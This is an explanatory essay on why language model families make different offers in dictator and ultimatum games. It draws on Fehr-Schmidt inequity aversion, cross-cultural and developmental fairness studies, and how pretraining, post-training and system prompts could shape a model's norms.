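# Why AI model families differ in their fairness norms

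## Fairness games and the stages of training a language model

Large language models are programs that learn from text how to continue it. Companies sell them as assistants and, more and more, as agents that buy, sell and negotiate on someone's behalf. An agent in that position has to divide money between its own side and another, and models from different developers do this very differently. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose how to split a sum with another player. GPT-5 mini, from OpenAI, offered the other player 7.5% on average. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek offered 33%, and Llama 3.2, from Meta, offered 68%. On a sum of $100, those shares come to $7.50, $33 and $68. (The averages pool sums from $10 to $10,000, and partners both human and artificial.)

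A fairness norm is a standard for how people should divide a gain or a burden. Applied to a language model, the term means only a regular pattern in its offers, refusals and judgments, whatever the cause. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama or Qwen. Differences in fairness norms between families could come from the text the models learned from, the later training that made them assistants, or the instructions they receive before a task. The cause matters most when agents from different families bargain with each other, since an agent that rejects anything below half may never reach a deal with one that offers 7.5%.

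Economists have measured fairness norms in people for more than forty years, mostly with two games. Researchers now have language models play the same games.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must take whatever the first leaves. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The sum stands for a surplus, the total gain that a deal creates for the parties to divide. Researchers can show a responder offers one by one or ask for the minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share the responder would take.

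In the dictator game, a player who cares only about their own money keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, if both players are like this, the responder accepts a cent because it is better than nothing, and the proposer expects this and offers a cent. Game theorists find this outcome by reasoning backwards from the last move, and they call it the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It rules out empty threats. For example, a responder may say they will refuse $10 out of $100, but once the $10 is offered, refusing it only makes them poorer.

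People play differently. According to the meta-analyses that Araujo and Uhlig cite, human proposers share slightly more than 40% on average, and half is the most common offer. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 ultimatum offers from several countries: 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum, about 4% were below 20%, and almost none exceeded half. Responders often rejected the low offers. Dictators are less generous, but most still give something. In a 1994 experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about a fifth of dictators gave nothing, about a fifth gave half, and the rest gave an amount in between.

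Even the human benchmark depends on how the experimenter sets up the game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares language models with villagers in northeast India who took part in a 2011 experiment. The villagers acting as proposers offered only 19% on average. Their instructions said that a money-minded responder should accept anything above zero, and some were dividing sums worth 1,600 hours of local wages. Either feature could have lowered the offers. A model that offers 40% is therefore about twice as generous as these villagers but close to the proposers in another experiment.

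### A formula for disliking inequality

Inequity aversion is willingness to give up some of one's own gain to avoid an unequal outcome. Fehr and Schmidt wrote it down as a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much a player values it. For two players, i and j, who receive amounts x_i and x_j, it reads:

U_i = x_i − a·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − b·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Player i values their own money, minus a penalty for inequality. The penalty is a times the gap if player j has more, and b times the gap if i has more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (b ≤ a). They also assume that b is at least 0 but less than 1, because a player with b = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to shrink their lead. A player with a = b = 0 is purely self-interested.

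The minimum acceptable offer follows in a few lines. Set the surplus to 1 and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. The responder would get s, the proposer 1 − s, and the gap between them would be 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s) to the responder. Refusing is worth 0, since both then have nothing and no gap remains. The responder accepts when s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

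s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

| a | Smallest acceptable share | Value of accepting $30 out of $100 | Response to $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/2 = 25% | 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 | accepts |
| 1 | 1/3 = 33% | 30 − 1 × 40 = −10 | refuses |
| 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 30 − 2 × 40 = −50 | refuses |

As a grows the threshold creeps toward one half and never reaches it, so an offer of half is always safe.

The dictator's choice depends on b instead. Suppose a dictator holds all of the $100 and considers giving away one dollar. This costs them 1 but narrows the gap by 2, because one side falls as the other rises, and narrowing the gap is worth 2b to them. If b is above one half, 2b exceeds 1, so they give that dollar and keep giving until each side has $50. They stop there because every further dollar would cost them 1 and also leave them with less than the other player. If b is below one half, even the first dollar costs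 them more than the smaller gap is worth, so they give nothing.

Under the linear formula, dictators give either nothing or half, but most of the dictators in the 1994 experiment did neither. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and suggest making the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the gap does. A large lead then bothers a dictator more per dollar than a small one, so the dictator stops giving somewhere short of half. The formula also can't account for Llama 3.2's average of 68%, because for any allowed values of a and b, a player never does better by offering more than half in either game.

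Estimates of a and b for people are moderate. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean a of 0.467 and a mean b of 0.331. A responder with that a would refuse any offer below about 24% of the total. A dictator with that b would give nothing, but b varies between people, and only some of them need a b above one half to produce the equal splits that experimenters see.

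### Preference, norm and strategy

A proposer may offer exactly half for different reasons. They may dislike ending up ahead, which is a preference about outcomes and is what b measures. They may be following a norm in the narrow sense, such as a rule that windfalls should be split evenly, which they would follow even when they did not prefer the result. Or they may want as much money as possible and expect a low offer to be rejected, in which case the equal offer is a strategy.

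Strategy alone can lead a selfish player to make a fairly generous offer. To match the ultimatum game data, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the money, 30% on a third and 10% on four ninths. A selfish proposer who faces a random member of that population does best by offering a third, which is accepted 90% of the time and earns the proposer an average of 60 cents per dollar. An offer of zero is accepted 30% of the time and earns 30 cents, while a quarter is accepted 60% of the time and earns 45 cents. Four ninths is always accepted but leaves the proposer only 56 cents.

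This is why researchers run both games. The other player can't refuse a dictator's offer, so if a player gives less as dictator than as proposer, the difference is a rough measure of strategy. Whatever the player still gives as dictator needs some other explanation. The comparison is harder to interpret in language models than in people. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models on both games, and only five offered more when the other side could refuse. They conclude that the other five failed to grasp the strategic difference between the games. Those five gave more as dictators than as proposers, which neither the Fehr-Schmidt formula nor a fixed rule predicts. A model that always split equally, for example, would give the same amount in both games even if it understood the difference. The prompts may partly explain the result, because both recommend the lowest possible offer and the ultimatum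 prompt includes a much longer argument for it.

Confusing the motives can also distort a measurement. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to models' play in the ultimatum game. For the responder, it looked for the switching point, the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time. The switching point is a sound guide to a; a value of 30%, for instance, implies a = 0.75. The paper estimated b from the model's average offer as proposer, which is less reliable. A proposer that knows the responder's threshold will offer exactly that amount for any b below one half. An average ultimatum offer therefore reflects what the proposer expects of the responder at least as much as any discomfort at being ahead.

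Distinguishing a preference from a rule requires a different change to the game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game in which the dictator starts with $100 and the other player receives four dollars for every dollar given. A dictator who dislikes inequality enough gives $20, which leaves both players with $80. One who follows the rule "give half" gives $50, which leaves the dictator with $50 and the other player with $200. One who wants the largest total gives everything away.

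Researchers can also measure norms in the narrow sense directly, by asking for judgments instead of choices. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), participants rated how socially appropriate each possible act was, such as refusing a $3 offer that a language model had made for someone else. Raters don't give up any of the money by answering, so their ratings can record what they think is proper even when they would act differently.

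These distinctions matter because the same offers can be explained in different ways, as two versions of one paper show. In the first version, from early 2026, Araujo and Uhlig described the offers above one half as an "altruistic mode" and suspected that training for politeness had produced them. In the abstract of the revised version, they attribute the same offers to acceptance risk, meaning that the models were generous to avoid a refusal. Their evidence was the explanations the models wrote alongside their offers. Mistral, a small French model, advised one user to keep $1 of $10 and give away $9 because this was most likely to yield a payout above zero. This is poor strategy, since an offer of half would almost certainly have been accepted. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated rationale does not reliably show how a model arrived at its number.

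### Where a norm could enter a model

A developer builds a language model in stages, and each stage offers a different way in for a fairness norm.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but was never trained to act as an assistant. The training text will have included textbooks that derive the one-cent offer, reports of experiments in which people refuse it, and many arguments over who should get what. A base model could therefore absorb several incompatible norms, and which one it expresses could depend on how a question is worded. Araujo and Uhlig considered whether models merely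 reproduce the experimental literature and judged from the written rationales that this plays little or no role. Given their own warning about rationales, it remains a possibility.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the parameters afterwards, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still predicts text, but the text is now example conversations in which an assistant answers well. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many of the rest. If the assistant in the examples recommends even splits, or habitually puts the other party first, the model learns to do the same. Norms could also pass between families when a model from one family generates examples for a model from another. The DeepSeek model that offered 33% was trained on such examples. DeepSeek took a base model from Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba,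 and fine-tuned it on answers generated by its own R1 model.

In preference optimisation, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind that raters favour. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the ratings. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This training could affect bargaining even if no rater has seen a bargaining problem. If raters like accommodating answers, the model may also become more accommodating when bargaining over money. Araujo and Uhlig conjectured this in the first version of their paper, but they could not confirm it because they tested only finished models and did not compare them with the same models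 at earlier stages of training.

Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. A model trained hard on problems with one right answer might treat the ultimatum game as another such problem and calculate that the best offer is one cent. If the training tasks include negotiations scored by profit, they would encourage low offers more directly.

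The system prompt is a standing instruction that the deployer places before the conversation. It changes none of the model's parameters and affects the model only while it remains there. In the dictator game with quadrupled gifts, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* used this system prompt: "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." A separate user message then gave the sum and asked for a single whole number. Araujo and Uhlig used the system prompt only to set the format of the answer and described the game in the user message. Neither system prompt mentions fairness. A company's prompt for a purchasing agent might well mention it, or might tell the agent to get the lowest price it can.

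GPT and Llama differ at all of these stages, so comparing them cannot show which stage caused a difference in their behavior. Comparing successive versions built from the same base model is more informative. If a base model and its fine-tuned successor make different offers under the same prompt, the training between them caused the difference. The effect of a system prompt is even easier to test, since a researcher can quickly rewrite the prompt without changing the model. Pretraining is the hardest stage to test, because a controlled comparison requires training a second model from scratch on different text.

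## How social environment shapes fairness norms in people

Researchers who study human norms face much the same difficulty as those who study pretraining, because they can't raise the same child in two different societies. Most of their evidence comes from comparing societies that already differ and from observing children as they grow up. A few experiments have changed part of the environment at random, and these provide stronger evidence of cause.

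### Offers in small-scale societies

Early players of the ultimatum game were nearly all university students, and their offers varied little between countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, nomadic herders and slash-and-burn farmers. The players divided a day or two's wages, usually without knowing who their partner was. The researchers tested whether each player understood the rules and excluded those who seemed confused.

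Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, a community of whale hunters in Indonesia, compared with about 44% in industrial societies. Responders differed just as widely. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half of these were 30% or lower. Au and Gnau villagers in Papua New Guinea refused offers above one half about as often as low ones. Someone who followed the Fehr-Schmidt formula would never refuse more than half, because with b below 1, accepting it is always better than getting nothing.

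To explain the differences, the researchers ranked the societies on two scales. "Payoffs to cooperation" is how much a group gains from producing things together. A Lamelara whaling canoe needs a dozen people or more, while Machiguenga families work almost entirely on their own. "Market integration" is how much people rely on buying and selling in daily life. Together, the two rankings accounted for 68% of the variation between groups in average offers. A player's sex, age and relative wealth had no significant effect.

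Henrich and colleagues think that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled, and then did what would be proper there. Several of the more unusual results fit local customs:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little sharing or exchange outside the family |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 | Many hunters share meat reluctantly, for fear of gossip and ostracism |
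| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | A large unrequested gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to share out |

Fear of refusal explains little of the proposers' generosity. Among the groups for which researchers could estimate the most profitable offer, only Hadza proposers came close to it, and every other group offered more on average.

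The samples were small, though. The Machiguenga average comes from 21 offers, and in five of the groups the rejection rate for low offers is based on one such offer. The 68% figure comes from fewer than twenty groups, which the researchers themselves ranked.

A second round of fieldwork dealt with some of these problems. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tested 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. They replaced the ranking of market integration with a measurement, the percentage of a household's calories that it buys instead of growing, hunting or fishing. This was 0% for the Hadza and 100% for participants in Accra and Missouri. They also added the dictator game and a game with a third player, who receives half as much as the sum being divided and can give up a fifth of that to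 make an unfair divider lose three times the amount given up.

Market integration, measured as the share of food that people buy, predicted higher offers in all three games. With age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size held constant, a 20-percentage-point increase in that share went with offers 2 to 3.4 points higher. Groups' average dictator offers ranged from 26% to 47%, and market integration alone accounted for 52% of the variation between these averages. Even the full set of variables explained only about 10% of the variation between individual dictators' offers, so people who live under the same norm still differ a great deal. The Au are an exception at the group level, since they buy about 1% of their food but make fairly high offers.

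Willingness to punish depended on community size. The statistical model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero in a community of 50 people and half the stake in a community of 5,000. The researchers' explanation is that gossip can keep people fair in a small village, but reputations spread poorly in a large community, so strangers have to punish unfairness at their own expense. The evidence on religion is weaker. Christians and Muslims offered about 10 points more than others in the ultimatum game, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for continent. Very few participants followed neither religion, and the researchers call any conclusion about religion tentative.

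### What the comparison between societies leaves open

This evidence doesn't show that markets make people fair. Fair dealing makes trade easier, so communities that already had fair norms may have attracted more trade. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues expect norms and markets to have grown together, each supporting the other. A third factor could also explain both.

The structure of a society might affect its fairness norms independently of its markets. In *Fair Topologies*, Mosleh and Heydari (2017) simulated players who meet only their neighbours in a network and tend to copy the ones who earn more. Every population started with a random mix of strategies, but average offers ended higher in networks of tight clusters and lower where nearly everyone played everyone else, so different norms can arise among players who begin alike. However, if joining a market means dealing with many more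 partners, the simulation predicts lower offers in societies with more market trade, whereas the field data show higher ones.

A different objection is that the games are strange to the people playing them. The researchers replied that they used the same protocol everywhere, and that conversations afterwards mostly convinced them that players did not expect their choices to become public. The 2010 fieldwork also reproduced the earlier ultimatum results in four of the places the team revisited. These replies make simple confusion unlikely, but they do not settle what a low offer means, since a Machiguenga player who offers 26% may be very generous at home. An essay in Evonomics argues that anonymous games for cash measure "market norms", and that someone who offers little to a stranger is favouring family and local friends.

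### How children come to follow the local norm

If norms come from the social environment, young children everywhere should behave alike and then differ more as they get older. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. The children in each pair sat face to face while an experimenter set out treats for both, and one child could accept or reject the split. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. Some splits gave each child one treat, while others gave one child four and the other one, with either child getting the larger share.

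In all seven societies studied, children came to reject splits that left them with less. They did so by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject splits that left them with more, and they did so at later ages.

The two refusals differ under the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Accepting one treat while a peer gets four is worth 1 − 3a, which is negative when a exceeds 1/3, as the adult average of 0.467 does. Accepting four treats while the peer gets one is worth 4 − 3b, which is negative only if b exceeds 4/3, and Fehr and Schmidt require b to be less than 1. The formula therefore does not allow for a child who gives up four treats because a peer would get only one. The child may be following a rule. They may also want to look fair to the peer sitting opposite, a possibility that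 Blake and colleagues raise.

The pattern across countries is suggestive, but the explanations for it are guesses. In Uganda, for example, Western teachers and researchers often visited the participating schools and could have brought Western norms with them. The results also depend on the reward. In *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality*, McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken (2022) had 104 pairs of adults in Massachusetts play the same game. The adults rejected only the splits that left them with less when the reward was money, but also rejected those that left them with more when it was candy.

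*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) compares children's choices with those of the adults around them. In the study, 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies played a simplified dictator game. Each player chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while an absent peer got the other. Among adults, 54% of Americans shared, compared with 20% of the Hadza and 20% of the Shuar of Ecuador.

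Adults were more likely to share if they judged sharing correct, and also if other people in their society did, regardless of their own view. A social norm, unlike a private conviction, would produce this second link. However, the adults gave their judgments after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

Children's choices began to follow those of local adults at about age 8, and the link became statistically reliable at about 10. The link was weakest where adults disagreed. In Pune, India, and Tanna, Vanuatu, adults were split roughly evenly over both what to do and what was correct, and older children shared less than adults did. House and colleagues suggest that mixed signals make a norm harder to learn.

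An earlier study by House's team, summarised in The Psychologist, found that American children became more generous as they grew older, while Fijian children became more selfish until early adolescence. These differences appeared when giving meant losing something, but not when children could be generous without losing anything.

### Watching and being told

Children could learn a norm by watching adults or by being told what is right. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied both in two villages in the Republic of the Congo where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. The BaYaka expect anyone with food to share it with whoever asks. Among the Bandongo, food belongs to the family, and what a person owes depends on kinship and status.

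Lew-Levy and colleagues asked 35 Bandongo and 31 BaYaka adults how they had learned to share within their own group. Twenty-two Bandongo mentioned instruction, such as a father scolding a child for eating alone, while 24 BaYaka mentioned watching and imitating others. The researchers suggest that conditional rules need more explanation than a general duty to share, and that BaYaka children see more sharing because households live closer together. The adults were recalling their childhoods and may have forgotten less obvious kinds of teaching. No BaYaka adult mentioned being given the task of carrying food to other households, although the researchers saw children do this every evening.

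The same team also ran a dictator game with 179 children and adults. The results did not support their prediction that children would learn to share with their own group before learning to share with the other. They estimated that adults shared 36% to 45% of the time, depending on the group and the recipient, and that the youngest children shared 42% of the time. Because sharing changed so little between childhood and adulthood, the game cannot show when children learn the norm. The results also barely differed between two peoples whose everyday rules for sharing are very different. Lew-Levy and colleagues warn that anonymous games may be a poor guide to real sharing among people who mostly deal with those they know, so similar scores in a game may not mean similar norms.

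Children correct others as well as being corrected. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) covers 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish other people's selfishness in middle childhood, at about the age when their own choices were starting to resemble those of local adults.

### Experiments that change the environment

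The strongest evidence that a sustained change in a child's surroundings has a lasting effect comes from Germany. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen elementary school children a mentor for one year through an existing volunteer programme. The mentored children became more prosocial (roughly, more altruistic, trusting and considerate) than the control group, and the difference persisted in a follow-up two years later. Mentoring also closed the gap in prosociality between children from poorer and better-off families.

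Mentors were assigned at random, so the difference can be attributed to the programme. It is less certain which part of the programme produced the effect. Kosse and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis that good role models and intense contact with another person were responsible, but they did not vary these separately, and a mentor provides an example, advice and company all at once. Prosociality is also broader than a fairness norm, so a child can become more generous without changing their view of what counts as a fair share.

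Much briefer interventions also have an effect. In six of their eight societies, House and colleagues showed children one of three short videos, chosen at random, before the game. In the video, a local adult said either that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the opposite, or that both were fine. Compared with hearing that both were fine, hearing that sharing was right multiplied the odds of sharing by about four, and hearing that keeping both was right cut them by a little under two thirds. The effect of the generous message became reliable at around ages 6 to 8 in most places, but was already reliable at 4 in Berlin and Phoenix.

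The children may not have adopted a norm from the videos. Before choosing, each child also had to answer questions about which option the adult had called right and which wrong, so some may simply have done what an adult seemed to want. House and colleagues think this is likely for the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix.

Lew-Levy and colleagues describe another experiment that avoids part of this problem because the experimenters never said what was right. They told some German children aged 6 to 9 to share as they thought they ought to, and others to share as they wished. The children who heard "ought" shared more often. They must already have known a norm in favour of sharing, and the wording made them more likely to act on it.

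The name of a game may work in the same way. When Henrich and colleagues had the Orma of Kenya play a game in which everyone can pay into a common fund, the players quickly started calling it *harambee*, the local word for collecting money for a school or a road. They paid in 58% of their money, somewhat more than most Americans do in similar games. But the Orma chose the name themselves and might have been just as generous without it. An experimenter would have to randomly assign different names to the same game to isolate the name's effect.

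A short lesson in economic reasoning might lead people to make lower offers. Villagers in northeast India made low offers after hearing one, but some of them were dividing large sums, which could also explain their offers.

### Three channels and their counterparts in a model

These studies suggest that the social environment affects how people divide things in three ways: long exposure to what others do, correction and teaching, and cues in the situation. For a language model, the similar influences are pretraining, post-training and the system prompt, respectively. These parallels are hypotheses, and each leads to a testable prediction.

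Pretraining corresponds to long exposure in people. Children gradually come to choose as the adults around them do, even when nobody teaches them to, and a base model learns by predicting what people wrote. To test whether exposure matters, a researcher could train two small models from scratch on the same text, except that people in one version usually split things evenly and in the other usually keep most for themselves. If it does, the two base models should make different offers before any post-training, and the gap should widen as the altered passages make up more of the text. If pretraining also explains the differences between model families, their base models should already rank in roughly the same order as the finished assistants. Similar offers from all the families' base models would count against that explanation.

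Correction and teaching correspond to post-training, where a developer shows a model good answers and rewards some answers over others. If the analogy holds, offers should change between a base model and its successors in the same lineage, and the change should remain when the system prompt is removed or reworded. The mentoring programme made children more prosocial in general, even though the mentors weren't hired to teach them how to play dictator games. This makes it more plausible that training a model to give accommodating answers also raises its offers. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning two copies of one base model on answers with the same content, one set accommodating in tone and the other neutral, and comparing their offers.

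Situational cues correspond to the system prompt and the description of the game. The German children shared more when they heard "ought", although the word taught them nothing new about sharing. A model told to divide money "as you think you ought to" should therefore make different offers from one told to divide it "as you wish", and should return to its earlier offers once the instruction is removed. The effect should also depend on what the model has already learned, so calling a game *harambee* should raise contributions only if that includes the word's meaning.

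This also suggests a way to compare model families. Two models might hold similar norms but interpret a bare instruction to divide $100 differently, one as a game theory puzzle and the other as a request to be kind. If so, giving both models a detailed, familiar situation, such as two friends who have found $100 in the street, should bring their offers closer together. If the gap stays the same, it probably has a more basic cause than how the models read the task.

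### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a child, who grows up mainly in one society, a model is trained on text from many. The closest human parallel may be children in Pune or Tanna, where adults disagreed and children did not settle on the adult pattern. If a model likewise has no default norm, a prompt's wording should affect it more than it would an adult with one well-practised local norm.

A model also loses nothing when it gives away $68 out of $100, whereas the Tsimané and the Hadza divided real wages or goods. This could matter a great deal, because children's sharing diverged across cultures only when it meant giving up something of their own. A model's generosity may resemble what people say about fairness more than what they do when they have something to lose.

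The parallel between correction and post-training is also loose. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, which is closer to how the BaYaka say they learned than to a father's scolding. People also receive correction from many people. Parents, relatives and peers taught the villagers in the Congo to share, and in large communities strangers punish unfairness at their own expense. This shared correction keeps neighbours' norms fairly close together. A model's norms depend far more on one developer, who can change the behaviour of every copy in a single training run. Other models put no pressure on it to make offers like theirs, so model families could drift much further apart than neighbouring villages do.

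## How model families differ in what they offer and refuse

Average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9% across the six language models that Araujo and Uhlig tested, nearly twice the spread across the fifteen small-scale societies, where they ranged from 26% to 58%. Minimum acceptable offers ranged from almost nothing to almost half. It is much less clear that the differences between models depend on the developer.

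### Six models in one ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig described the game to each model in a few plain sentences. They varied the sum ($10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000) and whether each side was an AI or a person, for a total of sixteen versions. When the proposer was a person, the model advised a user who asked how much to propose. They planned to collect 100 answers per version but settled on 50 after finding that the answers hardly varied. Each answer started from a blank context, and no offer went to a responder. In separate prompts, the models named the lowest share they would accept or the user should accept.

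| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Average offer | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | not public | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 27 | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | DeepSeek | 32 | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (large) | Meta | 70 | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 7 | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (small) | Meta | 3 | 67.9% | 36.3% |

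Every model offered more on average than the minimum it would accept, and the models that offered more mostly had higher minimums too. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a is the weight on getting less than the other player. Mistral's minimum of 46.7% implies an a of about 7, compared with 0.467 in people and practically zero for GPT-5 mini.

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the Star Trek character, proposers keep nearly everything and responders accept nearly any offer. In "human mode", proposers offer close to half and responders refuse low offers. In "altruistic mode", proposers give away more than half. A model can change modes between versions of the game. The models that gave away more than half in some versions kept most of the money or split it evenly in others.

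The large Llama model changed the most. It gave away about 92%, by the researchers' estimate, when it played for itself against another AI for $10, but recommended about 20% when it advised a person. Its overall average of 44% looks like a human average only because it mixes very high offers with very low ones.

The model may be generous with its own money and careful with the user's, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the difference. Only the advice prompts begin with "I need your help with an economic problem", which could by itself steer a model toward the textbook answer. Araujo and Uhlig did not test the phrase separately. The small Llama model also received it and lowered its offers by only about 5 points, so if the phrase is responsible, it affects some models far more than others.

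Offers also depend on whether the other player is a person or an AI. According to the regression estimates, the DeepSeek model offered a person half at every stake when it played for itself, but recommended offering only 10% when it advised a user facing an AI. Gemma, by contrast, offered people about 24 points less than it offered AIs.

Larger sums generally made the models less generous. Each tenfold increase lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 points in four of the models, but raised Gemma's by about 6 points and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts no change, because the money and the penalty for inequality both grow tenfold.

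For four of the models, the sum and the two players' identities together account for 84% to 94% of the variation in offers, compared with only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. Those four models behave predictably in any one version of the game, but their offers differ too much between versions for a single percentage to describe them. The averages in the table may also give some versions more weight than others, because the researchers discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. They kept 1,600 offers from Gemma but only 1,200 from the small Llama model.

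### Commercial assistants and an older set of instructions

Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, close to what people offer.

Like most of the earlier models, the assistants offered more to people than to AIs, by 4 to 25 points. As responders, they also required 11 to 26 points more to accept an offer when they acted for a person. Gu suggests that repeated training on human feedback has led models to behave as if they were human, but this is a conjecture based on the behavior of finished products.

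Polachek and colleagues found a much wider range. They gave ten models the instructions from the 2011 experiment in India, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected 150 answers for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. The villagers in the 2011 experiment offered 19%.

| Developer | Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more when the other side can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
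| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |

The instructions begin with a request to respond as if human, which conflicts with a later argument that the smallest possible offer earns the most. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to following the argument. In the dictator game it almost always gave nothing, and in the ultimatum game its most common offer was a single rupee. GPT-5.1 received the same argument and offered 45%. When Polachek and colleagues repeated the request to respond as a human just before the model answered, offers rose in seven of the ten models.

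Models probably make these low offers despite being able to predict what people usually offer. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty models predict human behaviour, including play in economic games. General-purpose models predicted average behaviour more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ.

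### Punishing an unfair split between others

A responder who refuses a low offer punishes someone for treating them badly. People will also pay to punish someone for treating a stranger badly, and *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on this. A dictator divides 30 points with a receiver while an observer watches. The observer has 10 points and can pay between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the dictator's earnings to zero. The main comparison involved 1,017 adults and 4,068 simulated participants, which the researchers created by giving personas to four models.

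People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished much more at a split of 16:14 than at 15:15, then about as much at splits up to 20:10. Price also affected their choices less, and GPT-3.5 Turbo even punished more when punishment cost more. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the penalty for inequality grows in proportion to the gap, which is five times as large at 20:10 as at 16:14. The models' choices look more like a rule of punishing any unequal split.

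Participants in the main comparison rated their emotions before deciding, which probably strengthened this pattern. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues compared participants who gave these ratings with others who did not, and found that giving the ratings made punishment more common, including for slightly unequal splits. In three of the four models, the effect was larger than in people.

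Two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek. Each developer had one reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to price and closer to human behavior than GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. Whether a model reasoned mattered more than who made it, at least for sensitivity to price.

### Whether "family" is the right unit

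The two Llama models' average offers differ by 24 points. Six of the fourteen pairings of models from different developers in Araujo and Uhlig's sample have smaller gaps. The Llama models differ this much even though they are related. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by removing parts of a Llama 3.1 model and then training what remained to imitate a larger model, a process called distillation.

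The two Llama models behaved alike when they played for themselves against another AI for $10. Both gave away more than 80% by the researchers' estimate. Most of the gap between them appears when they advise a person, so a comparison limited to AIs playing for themselves would have suggested that the Llama family shares a norm.

The DeepSeek entry has a different problem, because it is an Alibaba Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune a smaller model in the same series, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025).

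The Qwen origin remains visible in behaviour. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by a fingerprint of their output. The 32-billion-parameter model in Araujo and Uhlig's sample was closest to Alibaba's own assistant version of the same base model, followed closely by the base model itself.

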